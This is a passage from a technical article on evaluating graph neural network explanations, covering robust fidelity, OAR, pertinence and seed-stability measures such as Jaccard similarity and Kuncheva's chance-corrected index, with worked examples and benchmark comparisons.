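\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G)-p(G\setminus R)\big], \qquad
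\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G)-p(S\cup T)\big].
$$

Each edge of the explanation enters $R$ with probability $\alpha_1$, and each edge outside it enters $T$ with probability $\alpha_2$. (Here $p$ is the probability of the true label, which is also the predicted label when the GNN is right.) Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 0 and $\alpha_2$ to 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so the scores are always zero. Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha_1$ to 0.1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.9, so that each measure removes about a tenth of the edges it samples from, and averaged over 50 random samples.

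To test the measures, they took planted or accepted answers and spoiled them by deliberate amounts, deleting some of the correct edges and adding some wrong ones. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edits separating the spoiled explanation from the correct one. Necessity should fall as explanations get worse, so the ideal value is −1. The results for two types of GNN, a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN), were as follows:

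| Dataset | GCN, ordinary necessity | GCN, robust necessity | GIN, ordinary necessity | GIN, robust necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The improvement is large, but with the GIN on Tree-Grid both versions rank explanations in exactly the reverse order, giving worse explanations higher scores. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this GNN generalises poorly on that task. If so, robust fidelity can fail badly when the model is weak, and users can't detect the failure from the score alone.

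The test is also easier than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues computed each correlation with the share of added wrong edges held fixed, then averaged the results. It therefore shows that robust fidelity can detect missing evidence, but not that it can detect added wrong edges. They also say that their measures do not solve the problem of explanation size.

Small edits have two further drawbacks. First, many samples delete nothing. If an explanation has three edges and each is deleted with probability 0.1, 73% of samples leave it intact, which wastes computation but is otherwise harmless. Second, and more seriously, small edits can make redundant evidence look unnecessary. If an explainer correctly marks both nitro groups in the earlier molecule, six edges in all, ordinary necessity is high because deleting both groups removes all the evidence. But deleting each edge with probability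 0.1 affects both groups in only 7% of samples. In the rest, at least one intact group supports the prediction, so the explanation appears almost unnecessary.

### Holding the explanation fixed

Another way to avoid isolated fragments is to have a generative model build a complete graph around the explanation. Fang and colleagues object that such a model introduces its own biases. In their mutagenicity data, every molecule with chlorine also has an amino group. A generator that has learned this pattern will add an amino group to a chlorine fragment, the GNN will correctly output "mutagenic", and the prediction will be attributed to the chlorine.

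Their alternative, OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness), keeps the explanation fixed and randomly adds and deletes edges in the rest of the original graph, producing many altered graphs. If the explanation contains the evidence that matters, these changes should have little effect on the output. OAR averages the probability of the original label across the altered graphs. The closer this average is to the original probability, the better the explanation.

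Some of the altered graphs will still be unrealistic, for instance because a change has broken a carbon ring. OAR therefore weights each graph by how typical it is, which it estimates with an auto-encoder, a neural network trained on the dataset to compress and reconstruct graphs. A graph that the auto-encoder reconstructs badly is probably unlike the data, so it counts for less in the average.

Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by how much of the ground truth they recovered, then checked which measures reproduced the ranking. On each of four datasets, ordinary removal ordered 5 to 11 of the 15 pairs of explainers correctly, and OAR ordered 14 or 15. The published figures are labelled Kendall correlations but are in effect the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing would give 0.5, not 0. OAR's agreement with the ranking is strong, but the ranking relies on ground truth that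 may be wrong about the model, including the disputed ground truth for mutagenicity.

OAR took 10 to 14 times as long per graph as ordinary removal. It also requires users to trust a second neural network as opaque as the first, a concern that Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend SimOAR, a simplified version that drops the auto-encoder and instead limits changes to a small share of the edges. SimOAR ordered 12 to 14 of the pairs correctly and took six to eight times as long as removal. It is close to robust sufficiency, which Zheng and colleagues developed independently in the same year.

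Neither version of OAR removes the explanation, so neither tests necessity. Both also have the old weakness about explanation size. An explanation that covers the entire graph gets a perfect score, because nothing is left to alter and the output cannot change.

### Comparing with random deletion orders

Nerini and colleagues accept that deletion produces strange graphs and use random deletions as a control. Their measure, pertinence, works on the explainer's ranking. The evaluator deletes edges one by one, from the highest score down, and records the output $C(k)$ after $k$ deletions. This stops after $K$ steps, when the prediction changes, the edges run out or the count reaches 100. The evaluator then does the same for $N$ random orders, which give outputs $C_j(k)$, and calculates

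$$
\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < C_j(k)\big].
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose deleting three bonds one at a time in the explainer's order lowers the probability to 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and deleting three in a random order lowers it to 0.85, 0.65 and 0.60. The explainer's order gives a lower probability after the first and third deletions, so its pertinence against this random order is 2/3. The probabilities are equal after the second deletion, perhaps because both orders have by then deleted the same two bonds.

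Both orders delete the same number of edges, so any harm caused by deletion itself affects both. The control is imperfect because an explainer that concentrates its deletions in one place may produce stranger graphs than random deletion does. Pertinence also ignores the size of the difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

Ties make the scores harder to interpret. Nerini and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of a random ranking, but the formula counts a tie as a failure. If two random orders tie at a share $q$ of the steps, each is ahead at half of the remaining steps on average, so a random ranking's expected score is $(1-q)/2$, or 0.40 when a fifth of the steps are ties. Some ties are unavoidable in small neighbourhoods. If a node has only four relevant edges and the prediction never changes, both orders have deleted all four by the last step, so even a perfect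 explainer cannot score above 0.75.

Nerini and colleagues recognise that ties can push a score below 0.5 even when the explanation is no worse than random. In their guidelines, they still recommend rejecting explanations that score below 0.5, but advise users to consider the context. Calculating the random level separately for each task would be safer.

This test also takes a lot of computation, since a hundred random orders with up to a hundred deletions each could require 10,000 runs of the GNN for one explanation. Stopping once the average had settled reduced the number of orders to 35–40. Node features cannot simply be deleted, so the evaluator replaces their values with those from a typical example of another class. If that class consists of several distinct groups, one typical example may represent it poorly, and the explainer's order then loses much of its advantage over random orders.

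### What the scores can and cannot compare

The repairs give different results. Integrated Gradients, for example, is among the best methods on pertinence but did worse than random deletion in GInX-Eval. The tasks and datasets were different, so this isn't a strict contradiction, but someone who read only one of the two papers would think the matter was more settled than it is.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that such disagreement is a general problem. Existing metrics of faithfulness, their term for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, are not interchangeable, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. The definitions above give reason to expect this. Deleting everything outside the explanation, deleting a tenth of it and adding new edges to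 it are different experiments, and a model's output can be sensitive to one but not to another. An evaluator can compare two explainers on fidelity only by testing both on the same model with the same kind of edit and the same explanation size.

Even agreement between several metrics may not show that an explanation is faithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies self-explainable GNNs, which output an explanation with each prediction. It finds that these models can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. An attacker could use such explanations to hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute, but they also arise without an attacker. The paper proposes a metric that detects these cases. Its results concern built-in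 explanations and may not apply to explainers used on a model that is already trained.

Even a perfect fidelity measure may not identify a single best explanation. If a model treats the two nitro groups in the earlier molecule alike, they have equal sufficiency and equal necessity, so neither score can be used to choose between them.

Padding creates many more ties. Suppose the budget is five edges and only the three edges of the nitro group in our original nine-edge molecule affect the prediction. Any two of the other six edges can fill the remaining places, which gives 15 explanations with identical fidelity. An explainer could return a different one with every seed without any change in its score, even though two of these explanations may share only three of the seven edges that appear in either.

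## How is stability across random seeds measured?

If two of those padded explanations contain seven distinct edges between them and share three, their Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Seed stability is the average similarity over many pairs of runs of the same explainer on the same graph. Its value depends on the similarity measure, the budget and the number of runs, and papers often use the term "seed stability" for something else.

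### Repeating the run

The usual protocol has four steps:

1. Fix the trained GNN, the input graph, the explainer's settings and the budget $k$.
2. Run the explainer $R$ times, changing only its seed.
3. Reduce each mask to its $k$ highest-scoring edges and calculate the similarity of every pair of explanations.
4. Average over the pairs, then do the same for other graphs and average over those.

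If $E_1, \dots, E_R$ are the explanations of one graph $G$, the first average is

$$
\text{stability}(G) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(E_i, E_j).
$$

Kosan and colleagues followed this protocol with three seeds and a budget of ten edges, and reported the three pairwise results separately. Nerini and colleagues skipped the cut in the third step and compared whole masks. They also ran the explainer twice for every comparison instead of reusing runs. This makes the comparisons statistically independent, so the error of their average is easy to calculate. However, 36 comparisons then take 72 runs, while comparing every pair would take only nine.

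The cut in the third step needs a rule for ties. The two nitrogen–oxygen bonds in the example molecule occupy equivalent positions in the graph, so an explainer that respects this symmetry gives them equal scores. If the budget has room for only one of them, the software has to pick. The preprint *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tested different rules on the same importance scores. The Jaccard similarity between runs was 1.0000 when the program always took the edge stored first and 0.8005 when it picked at random. A stability figure therefore means little unless the paper reporting it also states the rule for ties.

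### Explanations, scores and retrained models

Many papers report seed variation as the mean and standard deviation of a score, such as fidelity, over several runs. This doesn't measure how much the explanations differ. In the padded example, all 15 possible explanations have the same fidelity, so the standard deviation is zero, but two of them drawn at random have an expected Jaccard similarity of only 0.59. Similar explanations can also have very different fidelity, since replacing one bond of the nitro group may change the model's output a great deal.

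*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) reports the standard deviation of GNNExplainer's accuracy against known answers over five runs, and a "change rate", the average share of edges that differ between two runs. Both were large. Kosan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the explanations changed between seeds while their sufficiency stayed nearly constant. These results are compatible because accuracy is measured by comparing edges with the known answer, so it falls whenever a wrong edge replaces a correct one, whereas sufficiency falls only if the model's output changes.

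The standard deviation can also be small because of averaging. Suppose the fidelity of each graph's explanation varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other graphs. The average over 100 graphs then has a standard deviation of only 0.02. This smaller figure shows that the dataset average is reproducible, but a chemist who looks at one molecule still faces the larger variation. Averaging has this effect for GNNExplainer but not for PGExplainer, where a bad seed can affect the explanations of all the graphs at once.

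Some fidelity measures, including robust fidelity and pertinence, depend on random deletions, so the same explanation can get a slightly different score each time. Evaluators can remove most of this noise by using the same random deletions for every run.

Retraining the GNN adds another source of variation. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) present STORE, which trains a substitute GNN to handle the fractional edge weights that explainers use. They note that earlier work trained one GNN and ran the explainer ten times, changing only the explainer's seed. They instead train a new GNN and run an explainer on it for each of ten seeds, because some trained GNNs are much more robust to altered graphs than others.

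This is a sensible way to find out whether a method works in general, but the resulting spread has two causes. If $q$ is the score and $M$ the trained model, then

$$
\text{Var}(q) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_M\big(\mathbb{E}[q \mid M]\big)}_{\text{differences between GNNs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M\big(\text{Var}[q \mid M]\big)}_{\text{the explainer's own variation}}.
$$

Separating the variation due to the explainer's seed from the variation between GNNs requires more than one explainer run per GNN, for example five on each of the ten GNNs. On the dataset BA-2motifs, Chen and colleagues report an ROC AUC of 0.672 for PGExplainer with a standard deviation of 0.326, compared with a standard deviation of 0.107 for GNNExplainer. PGExplainer had the larger spread on all five datasets, which is expected if a seed affects all its explanations at once, although differences between the GNNs may also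 have contributed.

The second term is zero for a deterministic explainer. *LogicXGNN* (2025) presents such a method and repeats its experiments with three seeds that affect the whole pipeline, including GNN training. Any variation in those results comes from outside the explainer, so it does not measure seed stability.

### Other properties called stability

All these experiments keep the input graph fixed, whereas tests of perturbation robustness change it. *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* tests whether explanations stay similar when a minor change in structure leaves the prediction unaltered. It measures similarity with the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares two graphs by both their features and their connections. Kosan and colleagues test robustness by adding random edges and recalculating the Jaccard similarity. They call the result "stability", and use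 the same word for agreement between seeds and between explanations of different GNN architectures.

A published figure can combine perturbation robustness with seed variation. In the preprint *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) explain a model that flags suspicious interactions in a network that changes over time. Their stability score is the rank correlation between importance scores before and after a small change to the input, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For their own method they report 0.913 ± 0.010 over three seeds. The 0.913 measures perturbation robustness, and the 0.010 is the variation between seeds.

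In the same experiment, a gradient method scored only 0.405 on perturbation robustness, even though its seed stability is perfect by construction.

The preprint *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reports how much fidelity, interpretability and a separate stability score vary across seeds on 20 graphs per dataset, to show how much of any difference could be noise. The number of seeds is given as three in the text but five in the table captions. In another preprint, *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026), "stability" refers to how little fidelity changes as the explanation size changes. An explainer could do well on that measure and still pick different edges with every seed.

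### Comparing edge sets

If two explanations both have $k$ edges and share $r$ of them, their Jaccard similarity is

$$
J = \frac{r}{2k-r}.
$$

Jaccard similarity falls faster than the share of edges that two explanations have in common. If each explanation has ten edges, the similarity is 0.82 when they share nine, 0.54 when they share seven, and 0.33 when they share five. A similarity of 0.5, roughly what Kosan and colleagues give as typical of GNNExplainer, therefore means that the explanations share six or seven of their ten edges.

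Because an average similarity doesn't show which edges recur, the evaluator can calculate the selection frequency $\hat p_e$, the fraction of runs that select each edge. Suppose four runs on the example molecule, with a budget of five edges, all select the three edges of the nitro group. They fill the other two places with ring bonds: $a$ and $b$ in the first and third runs, $a$ and $c$ in the second, and $d$ and $e$ in the fourth. The selection frequency is 1 for each nitro edge, 0.75 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$, and 0.25 for $c$, $d$ and $e$. A chemist can see from these frequencies that the nitro group is the stable part of the explanation.

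The frequencies also determine the average overlap. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, prove that

$$
\text{average overlap} = k - \sum_e s_e^2, \qquad s_e^2 = \frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_e(1-\hat p_e),
$$

where $s_e^2$ is the variance of the selection of edge $e$ across runs. Here the variances sum to 1.33, so two runs share 3.67 edges on average. (Comparing the six pairs directly gives the same number.) Feature selection is the task of choosing which input variables a model should use. The result carries over because it concerns only how repeated selections overlap, whatever the items are.

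Evaluators can also calculate the variance of each edge's soft-mask score across seeds, without applying a cutoff. This variance depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the user sees the same edges. A variance of 0.001 is negligible if the scores of important and unimportant edges differ by 0.5, but not if they differ by 0.02.

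### Comparing whole masks

Nerini and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by dividing each mask by its length. They take the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ from two runs, restricted to edges that can affect the prediction, and calculate

$$
\rho(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{s_1}{\lVert s_1 \rVert} - \frac{s_2}{\lVert s_2 \rVert} \right\rVert,
$$

where $\lVert s \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For node features, they calculate one distance for the explained node and another for its neighbourhood, and average the two.

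The similarity is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that point in exactly opposite directions. Masks like GNNExplainer's have no negative scores, so they cannot point in opposite directions, and even two with no edge in common have a similarity of 0.29. If every score in both masks is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the expected similarity is about 0.65.

The measure gives much higher values when all the scores are similar. Suppose a graph has 30 edges, and in each run every edge gets a score of 0.5 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. An edge's scores in two runs then typically differ by 0.042, about 8.5% of their size. Half of that is 4.2%, so the similarity is 0.96. But the noise alone determines the ranking, so the ten highest-scoring edges in one run are unrelated to the ten in the next.

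The measures can also disagree when two runs report the same edges but score them differently. Suppose two masks are zero except on the same three edges, which score 1, 0.2 and 0.2 in one run and 0.2, 0.2 and 1 in the other. With a budget of three edges, both runs report those three, but their masks are far apart.

Barlaug (2021), in *LEMON*, which explains the matching of database records, uses a weighted Jaccard similarity that falls between comparing sets and comparing distances. When all the scores are positive, it is the sum of the smaller of each pair of scores divided by the sum of the larger. Applied to the two examples, the measures give:

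| Measure | All 30 scores near 0.5, random ranking | Same three edges, different emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of the top edges | about 0.2 (top 10) | 1 (top 3) |
| Weighted Jaccard similarity of all scores | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Unit-length measure of Nerini and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.46 |

If the software shows the user only the top edges, the evaluator should compare those edges. Comparing whole masks makes sense if the user sees every edge shaded by its score. Even then, 0.96 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated masks would score.

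GNNExplainer's starting weights provide one such reference point. Under PyTorch Geometric's settings, two random sets of starting weights for the nine-atom molecule have an expected similarity of about 0.85 on the unit-length measure, before any training. On a graph of 100 nodes it is about 0.95, because the software draws the starting scores from a narrower range on larger graphs. These values are calculated, but they show why GNNExplainer's edge scores of 0.96 to 0.99 in the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues are not enough to establish that its runs select the same edges.

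### Agreement by chance

Edge sets can also agree by chance. If two runs each select $k$ of $n$ edges at random, each edge in the first selection has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the second. The expected overlap is therefore $k^2/n$, which gives a Jaccard similarity of about

$$
\frac{k^2/n}{2k-k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}.
$$

With 30 edges, this is 0.2 for a budget of 10 and 0.5 for a budget of 20. An explainer can therefore appear more stable just because it reports more edges.

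The size of the graph matters just as much. Kosan and colleagues used a budget of ten edges on all their datasets. The average graph sizes they give imply a chance level of about 0.05 for IMDB-B (film collaborations, 97 edges per graph), 0.19 for Mutagenicity (31 edges) and 0.45 for AIDS (molecules, 16 edges). A similarity of 0.45 would therefore be far above chance on IMDB-B but no better than chance on AIDS. Any graph with ten edges or fewer gets a perfect score, because its explanation is the whole graph.

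In 2007, Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction that subtracts the expected overlap and divides by the largest possible improvement on it:

$$
I_C = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n} = \frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}.
$$

The index is 1 for identical sets, about 0 for random ones and negative for sets that overlap less than expected by chance. Suppose two runs on a 30-edge graph each select ten edges and share six. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.43, and the index is $(180-100)/200 = 0.4$. If the budget is 20 and they share 16 edges, the index is still 0.4, but the larger budget alone raises the Jaccard similarity to 0.67.

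For several runs, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs. In the example with four runs on the molecule, the average Jaccard similarity is 0.60, but chance alone would give about 0.38. The average index is 0.40.

Nogueira and colleagues checked 15 published measures against five requirements, including correction for chance, and found that none met them all. Jaccard similarity failed only the correction for chance. They proposed a measure based on the selection variances $s_e^2$ that equals Kuncheva's index when all the sets have the same size and also works when the sizes differ. This is useful for explainers because a threshold or a rule that keeps tied edges can produce explanations of different sizes. They interpreted its values using a scale from research on agreement between human raters, where values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. These cut-offs are conventions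 and were not derived from what users of graph explanations need.

The corrected value still depends on two choices, the first of which is which edges to count in $n$. For node classification, $n$ should include only the edges within reach of the explained node. Suppose two ten-edge explanations share four edges, the neighbourhood has 30 edges and the whole graph has 4,100. The index is 0.10 with $n = 30$ and 0.40 with $n = 4{,}100$. The larger value mostly reflects that the explainer searched in the right neighbourhood, which the structure of the GNN already guarantees.

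The chance level of $k^2/n$ assumes that a random explainer would select every edge equally often. If a method always prefers edges next to the explained node, its runs will share more than $k^2/n$ edges on average, even if it ignores the model. An evaluator who suspects this can estimate the chance level by simulating random explanations with the same preference.

### How many runs are enough?

Three seeds give three pairwise comparisons, but these aren't independent, because each run appears in two of them. Kosan and colleagues tested TAGExplainer, which trains one explainer for all graphs. On MUTAG, the smaller mutagenicity dataset, the similarity of its explanations was 0.36 between runs 1 and 2, 0.43 between runs 1 and 3, and 0.72 between runs 2 and 3. Both low values involve run 1. Three runs are too few to tell whether run 1 was a rare outlier or whether a third of all runs would turn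 out like it.

For GNNExplainer, the three pairwise results differed by at most 0.01 on each of the six datasets, probably again because they are averaged over graphs, each with its own random start. Three seeds may therefore be enough to estimate GNNExplainer's average stability on a large dataset, but they are too few for a method trained once for all graphs, or for drawing conclusions about any single graph.

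Nogueira and colleagues provide a way to calculate the uncertainty from the runs instead of the pairs. For each run $i$, let $A_i$ be the sum of the selection frequencies of its edges, which is low when the run is unusual. If all the explanations have $k$ edges, their formula for the standard error of the corrected index reduces to

$$
\text{SE} = \frac{2}{R}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)^2}}{k(1-k/n)}.
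$$

In the molecule example, the four values of $A_i$ are 4.25, 4.00, 4.25 and 3.50, and the standard error is 0.14. A 95% interval around the index of 0.40 runs from about 0.13 to 0.67, which covers poor to good agreement. The interval is rough because the formula is meant for larger numbers of runs. If the runs remained this variable, narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side of the index would take about 30 runs.

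Nerini and colleagues also use 30 as a minimum, but for pairs. They start checking for convergence after 30 comparisons and stop by 100. They stop earlier if the standard error falls below about 0.026 or the average is clearly different from 0.5. The second condition suits pertinence, because they treat 0.5 as the pertinence score of a random ranking. It means little for stability, because even unrelated masks can score 0.65 and would soon satisfy it. Thirty comparisons require 60 runs, and GNNExplainer took up to 2.7 seconds per run in their benchmark. At that speed, the minimum takes almost three minutes for one prediction and four and a half hours for 100 predictions.

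When papers compare explainers, readers need to know whether a difference is larger than the variation between seeds. Nekka and colleagues treat differences below two standard deviations as ties, and warn that tables based on one seed can contain differences smaller than this variation. In their own work, a change in how they train their explainer raised one fidelity score, which measures how well the explainer identifies the moment that mattered most for an alert, from 1.081 to 1.601. They give this gain as 0.519 ± 0.226, or 2.3 standard deviations, and count it as real. They do not claim that a gain in the characterization score, from 0.209 to 0.286, is real.

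The rule is useful, but its result depends on how one calculates the standard deviation. The two versions had standard deviations of 0.427 and 0.364. If their results were independent, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.56, and the rule would count the gain as a tie. The published standard deviation of the difference is smaller, at 0.226, presumably because Nekka and colleagues compared the versions seed by seed and their scores tended to rise and fall together. Pairing the runs this way is legitimate and usually more precise.

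Three seeds still provide weak evidence. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anything from half to six times the estimate. A paired t-test on the gain gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Even ten seeds may not be enough when the spread is large. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, STORE raised PGExplainer's score on BA-2motifs from 0.672 to 0.758, which they describe as a 12.8% relative gain. The standard deviations were 0.326 and 0.232, much larger than the gain of 0.086, so the gain could be noise unless a seed-by-seed comparison shows otherwise. The broader pattern is more convincing, since STORE improved the average score in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset. But those 25 results are not independent if different explainers shared the same ten trained GNNs.

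## How much do explanations change between seeds, and why?

One experiment in the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues (2023 preprint, published at ICLR 2024) changes only the explainer's seed. It runs five explainers with three seeds each on six datasets and compares the ten highest-scoring edges.

GNNExplainer and CF² optimise a new mask for every graph, while PGExplainer, TAGExplainer and RCExplainer each train one network for all graphs. CF² and RCExplainer can also search for edges whose removal changes the label, but here they searched only for edges that preserve it.

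The table gives the average Jaccard similarity over the three pairs of seeds, with the chance-corrected index in brackets. The graph sizes, chance levels and bracketed values are approximate, calculated from the published totals and averages.

| Dataset | Edges per graph | Chance level | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 (0.71) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.86 (0.80) | 0.84 (0.77) | 0.96 (0.95) |
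| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 (0.45) | 0.79 (0.76) | 0.52 (0.36) | 0.50 (0.33) | 0.88 (0.87) |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 (0.46) | 0.77 (0.81) | 0.69 (0.72) | 0.76 (0.80) | 0.72 (0.76) |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.60 (0.64) | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.72 (0.76) | 0.79 (0.83) |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 (0.35) | 0.34 (0.43) | 0.42 (0.53) | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.88 (0.93) |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 (0.23) | 0.32 (0.43) | 0.70 (0.80) | 0.61 (0.73) | 0.73 (0.82) |

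GNNExplainer had the lowest agreement between seeds on every dataset except MUTAG. On IMDB-B, two of its runs shared only about three of their ten edges. RCExplainer had the highest average agreement on every dataset except Mutagenicity, with individual comparisons ranging from 0.70 to 0.97.

GNNExplainer's similarity across seeds falls steadily as the graphs get larger, and chance explains part of this. Its corrected index averages 0.44 over the six datasets. If the index were 0.44 on every dataset, the Jaccard similarity would still range from 0.33 on IMDB-B to 0.65 on AIDS, about half the actual spread. For MUTAG, Mutagenicity and NCI1, this calculation comes within 0.02 of the measured values, so graph size could account for nearly all the differences between those three.

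The calculation treats every graph in a dataset as average in size. But molecules with ten edges or fewer get a perfect score automatically, so they may account for more of GNNExplainer's good result on AIDS than the corrected index suggests.

Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations across GNN architectures, where one would expect much less agreement because the models themselves differ. RCExplainer's similarity fell from 0.88 to about 0.40 on Proteins and from 0.73 to about 0.30 on IMDB-B. GNNExplainer's similarity hardly changed, staying at 0.28 on Proteins and going from 0.18 to 0.17 on IMDB-B.

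The edges that GNNExplainer selects repeatedly therefore seem to depend little on which GNN it explains. GNNExplainer may tend to select certain edges whatever the model. It is less likely that the architectures learned the same rule, because RCExplainer's explanations should then have agreed better too. If the runs on different architectures used the same explainer seed, identical starting scores could also have contributed.

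### High similarity between whole masks

Nerini and colleagues report far higher stability for GNNExplainer. Its edge masks scored 0.96 to 0.99 on node classification, node regression, edge classification and edge regression. GraphMask, which learns to identify the messages a GNN doesn't need, scored 0.80 to 0.89.

These results need not contradict the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues. Whole masks can reach 0.96 when their edges have nearly equal scores, even if noise determines the ranking, as in the earlier example with 30 edges. If GNNExplainer's edge scores are that close together, its top ten edges could still change with every run.

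Flat masks would also explain why GNNExplainer's edge rankings were little better than random. Their pertinence was between 0.48 and 0.60, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for Integrated Gradients. GNNExplainer did much better on node features in node classification, with a pertinence of 0.90, so the problem is mainly with its edge scores.

This explanation is still a conjecture. A mask could have clearly separated scores and the same ranking in every run, yet have low pertinence because the ranking is wrong. The two benchmarks also used different datasets, tasks and GNNs. Measuring how much the top ten edges overlap between the masks that Nerini and colleagues already compared would settle the question.

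Their guidelines show that the whole-mask score is hard to interpret. They describe scores of 0.95 and above as suitable for regulatory reporting, but elsewhere warn that GNNExplainer's scores of 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for regulatory compliance.

### When the GNN changes too

Some recent measurements of how much an explainer varies between seeds also include differences between trained models. *GRAFT* selects the twenty most important node features for each class, and its seeds change both the GNN's initial parameters and the train/test split. Over five seeds, the Jaccard similarity of the selected features ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across 52 combinations of dataset and architecture.

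The least and most stable explanations both come from Squirrel, a graph built from Wikipedia. Two runs typically shared only one or two of their twenty features with a graph convolutional network, but they shared all twenty with a graph isomorphism network. Those twenty features did not preserve the isomorphism network's ability to classify, though. When it received only them, its fidelity score was 0.200 in every run, the score a model would get by giving every node the same one of the five labels.

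On the citation dataset Cora, explanations of the graph convolutional network had a similarity of 0.90 and a fidelity of 0.79. (An ablation in the same paper gives a similarity of 1.00 for what appear to be the same settings.) High agreement can therefore occur with either useful or useless features, even within one method.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested GNNExplainer on a task where theory suggests an answer. Their GNNs had to distinguish two kinds of random graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs place links at random, so most nodes have a similar number. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and each new node tends to link to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs.

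Each node had four features: its number of links (degree), its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number. The core number is the largest $k$ for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ links. All the GNNs classified every graph correctly, but the importance that GNNExplainer gave to most features changed with the seed, the architecture and the number of layers. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. The importances also varied in a harder task that used randomised versions of four real networks.

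Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to matter most, and for graph convolutional networks it usually didn't. They take this as a sign that the explanations are unreliable, but the explanations may be right. The graphs have 300 nodes and about 900 links, so the average degree is about six in both classes. Because the GNNs average over all nodes, the plain average of the degrees does little to separate the classes. Core number separates them more easily. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, almost every node has a core number of three, while many nodes in the corresponding Erdős–Rényi graph have a core number of four. A GNN that relies on core number would be using a sensible rule, and a differently trained GNN could use another.

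Changing the seed in this study also re-initialised the GNN, so we cannot tell from its results how much of the variation came from GNNExplainer. Retraining probably caused much of the variation, because the researchers averaged each feature's importance over all 300 nodes, which should cancel most of the noise from GNNExplainer's random starting scores.

### Several explanations of similar quality

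When the model stays fixed, explanations may vary between seeds because several are equally good. Kosan and colleagues draw this conclusion because GNNExplainer's explanations changed between seeds while their average sufficiency hardly did. The inference is plausible, but the average can stay steady even when the quality of individual explanations varies widely. Moreover, ten edges are more than half of an average molecule in the AIDS dataset, and many different sets of that size might therefore preserve the label.

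Even if every explanation is equally sufficient, the runs may have kept the same important edges and added different irrelevant ones. On Mutagenicity, a fixed core of five or six edges plus randomly chosen ones would produce about the similarity that GNNExplainer achieved. On IMDB-B, a core of two or three edges would be enough. Counting how often each edge is selected across seeds could distinguish runs that share a core from runs that found different evidence.

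Another check would be to give the GNN only the edges shared by two sufficient explanations of the same graph. If the shared edges preserve the prediction, the other edges are probably unnecessary. If they don't, the two runs have probably found different sufficient evidence.

Kosan and colleagues looked for redundancy in another way, by removing the explanations from the graphs and training a new GNN on what was left. Its accuracy stayed close to the original. When they removed SubgraphX's ten-edge explanations, for example, the new GNN reached 99% of the original accuracy on Mutagenicity, 92% on NCI1 and 86% on IMDB-B. They call the SubgraphX figures unreliable because so few graphs were used, but the pattern was similar for the other explainers.

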